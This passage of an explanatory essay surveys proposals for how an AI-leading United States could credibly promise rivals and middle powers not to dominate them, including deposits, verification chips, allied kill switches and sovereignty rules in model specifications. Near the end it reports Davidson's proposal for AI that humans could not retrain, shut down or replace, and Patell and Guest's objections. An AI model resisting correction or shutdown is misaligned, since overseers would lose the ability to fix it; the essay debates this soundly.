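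They consider four kinds of cost a government can take on to support a promise. Suppose dominating a rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either kind 30. The rival doesn't know which kind of government it faces.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
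| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow | Only if breaking the vow costs at least 100 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research into AI that obeys limits | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The yearly upkeep of that research | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit held by another country | Only if the deposit is worth at least 100 |

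A restrained government would accept an irrecoverable loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rival afterwards. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing about the government's intentions from it. A vow or a deposit can work without revealing those intentions, by making domination unprofitable for either type of government.

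The penalty for breaking a vow is unlikely to be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if they gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest consider deposits more promising, but vows and deposits both face what they call the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that has powerful AI. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of America's yearly output, but would be 0.3 per cent if the economy grew tenfold. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical treasures.

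The type-shift problem is that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. In an earlier example, a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of an aggressive government taking over. If each new president had a 5 per cent chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressive president would pass 10 per cent with the third.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making it impossible for the United States to trample others, for instance because its AI systems lacked the necessary abilities or always refused to help. But developers don't yet know how to make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every advanced system they knew of and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI limited to civilian science might still invent something useful for conquest, or help build a successor without those limits.

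More modest measures could begin soon, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or giving Congress more control over the use of force. The wording of such laws would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

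### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to prove to a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Proving it might take a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether the United States would gain such an advantage or want to use it. A promise of restraint might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

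Under the same 10 per cent threshold, a rival needs less reassurance if it is unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If it is certain, it must be at least 90 per cent confident that the United States won't abuse that advantage. If it sees only a one in four chance, 60 per cent confidence is enough, because a quarter of 40 per cent is 10 per cent. An imperfect promise could then prevent a war, although the rival would still face a substantial risk of being dominated.

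This reasoning gives Washington a motive to reassure China or Russia. Washington has much less reason to make a promise to a middle power that can't threaten a war, so that country would need other leverage to get one.

### Writing sovereignty into AI models

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. If developers published them, foreign governments could read the rule but couldn't tell whether the American armed forces' models followed it. Anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse requests, so inspectors would have to examine the models the armed forces were using, and again after every change.

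The government could also undo the rule by changing the specification or training another model. As long as it can, the rule gives AI systems little power. If the rule were permanent and reliable, AI systems would have a veto over military operations and would have to decide what counted as a violation. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as defence of another country, and a government planning a conquest could make a similar claim. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that American policy is moving away from such a rule.

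### Chips that enforce an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting such limits into hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could read everything going in and out. This processor could prove, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing any other details. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys that make such proofs trustworthy, and could also destroy the chip. The processor could also block forbidden work, under rules that might change only when several states signed an update.

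*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of promise that these chips could support. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting far ahead, by limiting computing power, requiring states to share their best models or letting them veto one another's largest training runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but rule out technology that threatened other states' security. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but it would be harder to check, since inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system for unforeseen weapons. Limits on computing power would be easier to check but would weaken as algorithms became more efficient.

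An international body could place inspectors in the factories and test finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every 1,000 devices produced would give it a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model out of the system, and if there were only one, these tests would almost certainly miss it.

A state with its own chip industry could leave the agreement by making ordinary chips, but this would take time and give others a chance to react. It would be more dangerous if one state found a flaw that unlocked its own chips while its rivals' stayed locked. That state could also refuse to sign the repair. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that chips that only report on compliance would probably make an agreement more stable than chips that enforce it, because other states could abandon their own limits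 as soon as they detected a violation.

This approach gives little power to AI systems and a great deal to the governments whose signatures control the rules. A middle power would therefore gain most if its signature were required. The technology may still take several years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite.

### Kill switches held by allies

Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, begins with US allies trading their support for access to American AI. To stop the US from breaking this deal once it no longer needs its allies, he suggests giving them kill switches that could destroy American data centres.

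The allies would have to confirm, without setting off the switches, that they worked and that every important data centre had one. The United States could secretly disable the switches, build data centres without them or copy its models elsewhere. The United States would also worry about accidents and hackers. If five allies each held a switch with a 1 per cent chance per year of accidental or unauthorised use, the chance of this happening at least once within ten years would be about 40 per cent. Requiring three allies to act together would make this less likely, but the United States could then escape the threat by winning over any three of them.

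Kill switches that people operate give AI systems no power, but allies might hesitate to use them because they would lose AI services they wanted and risk American retaliation. Patell and Guest consider an automatic version that would cut electricity to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. An automatic switch would not depend on the allies' willingness to act, but an error by an AI or sensor could disable the defences of a country that had attacked nobody.

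### AI that refuses to crush other states

The second stage of Davidson's plan is for middle powers to demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. He thinks the United States might give up little by agreeing, since conquering other countries is not an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

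The arrangement would be binding only if Americans could not undo it by any means, including retraining the AI, switching it off, replacing it with a stronger one or bombing its data centres. Davidson accepts that they would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which might seem insane to them. To verify the arrangement, other countries would have to judge "who would win this civil war" if people tried to take back control. Inspecting how developers had trained the AI would not be enough. He expects any such handover to be gradual, with no clear point at which it became irreversible.

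Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in an AI's behaviour indefinitely could also lock in malicious principles, and that making an AI impossible to modify would remove an important protection against accidents. Both Americans and foreigners would depend on the AI's goodwill, and Sparrow objects to this kind of dependence even when the master is kind. That is a great deal to accept to prevent a conquest that the United States might never attempt. A limit that officials can lift gives less protection, but voters and courts can still correct it.

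### Why bargaining early matters

The middle powers' leverage shrinks as the leader's economic and military advantage grows. Davidson therefore wants them to press now for published specifications of the powerful AI that the American government uses, and for military AI that obeys international law. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that states that accept a sovereignty guarantee may be too far behind to negotiate by the time unforeseen weapons appear. States may therefore prefer to use their existing power to demand a balance-of-power guarantee instead.

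The leader also has more to gain from a mutual promise while it is unsure of winning. If the United States thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China will reach superintelligence first, a promise that binds both countries would protect it if China won. Once the United States has won, the same promise only restricts it.

The weak have most to offer at a time when the means of enforcing promises to them are least developed. Depositing AI chips abroad would need less new technology than the other proposals. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, so an aggressive US government would have to overcome both the host and its intended victim at the same time. Middle powers that are already asking for data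 centres in return for access to AI could include this in the same negotiation.
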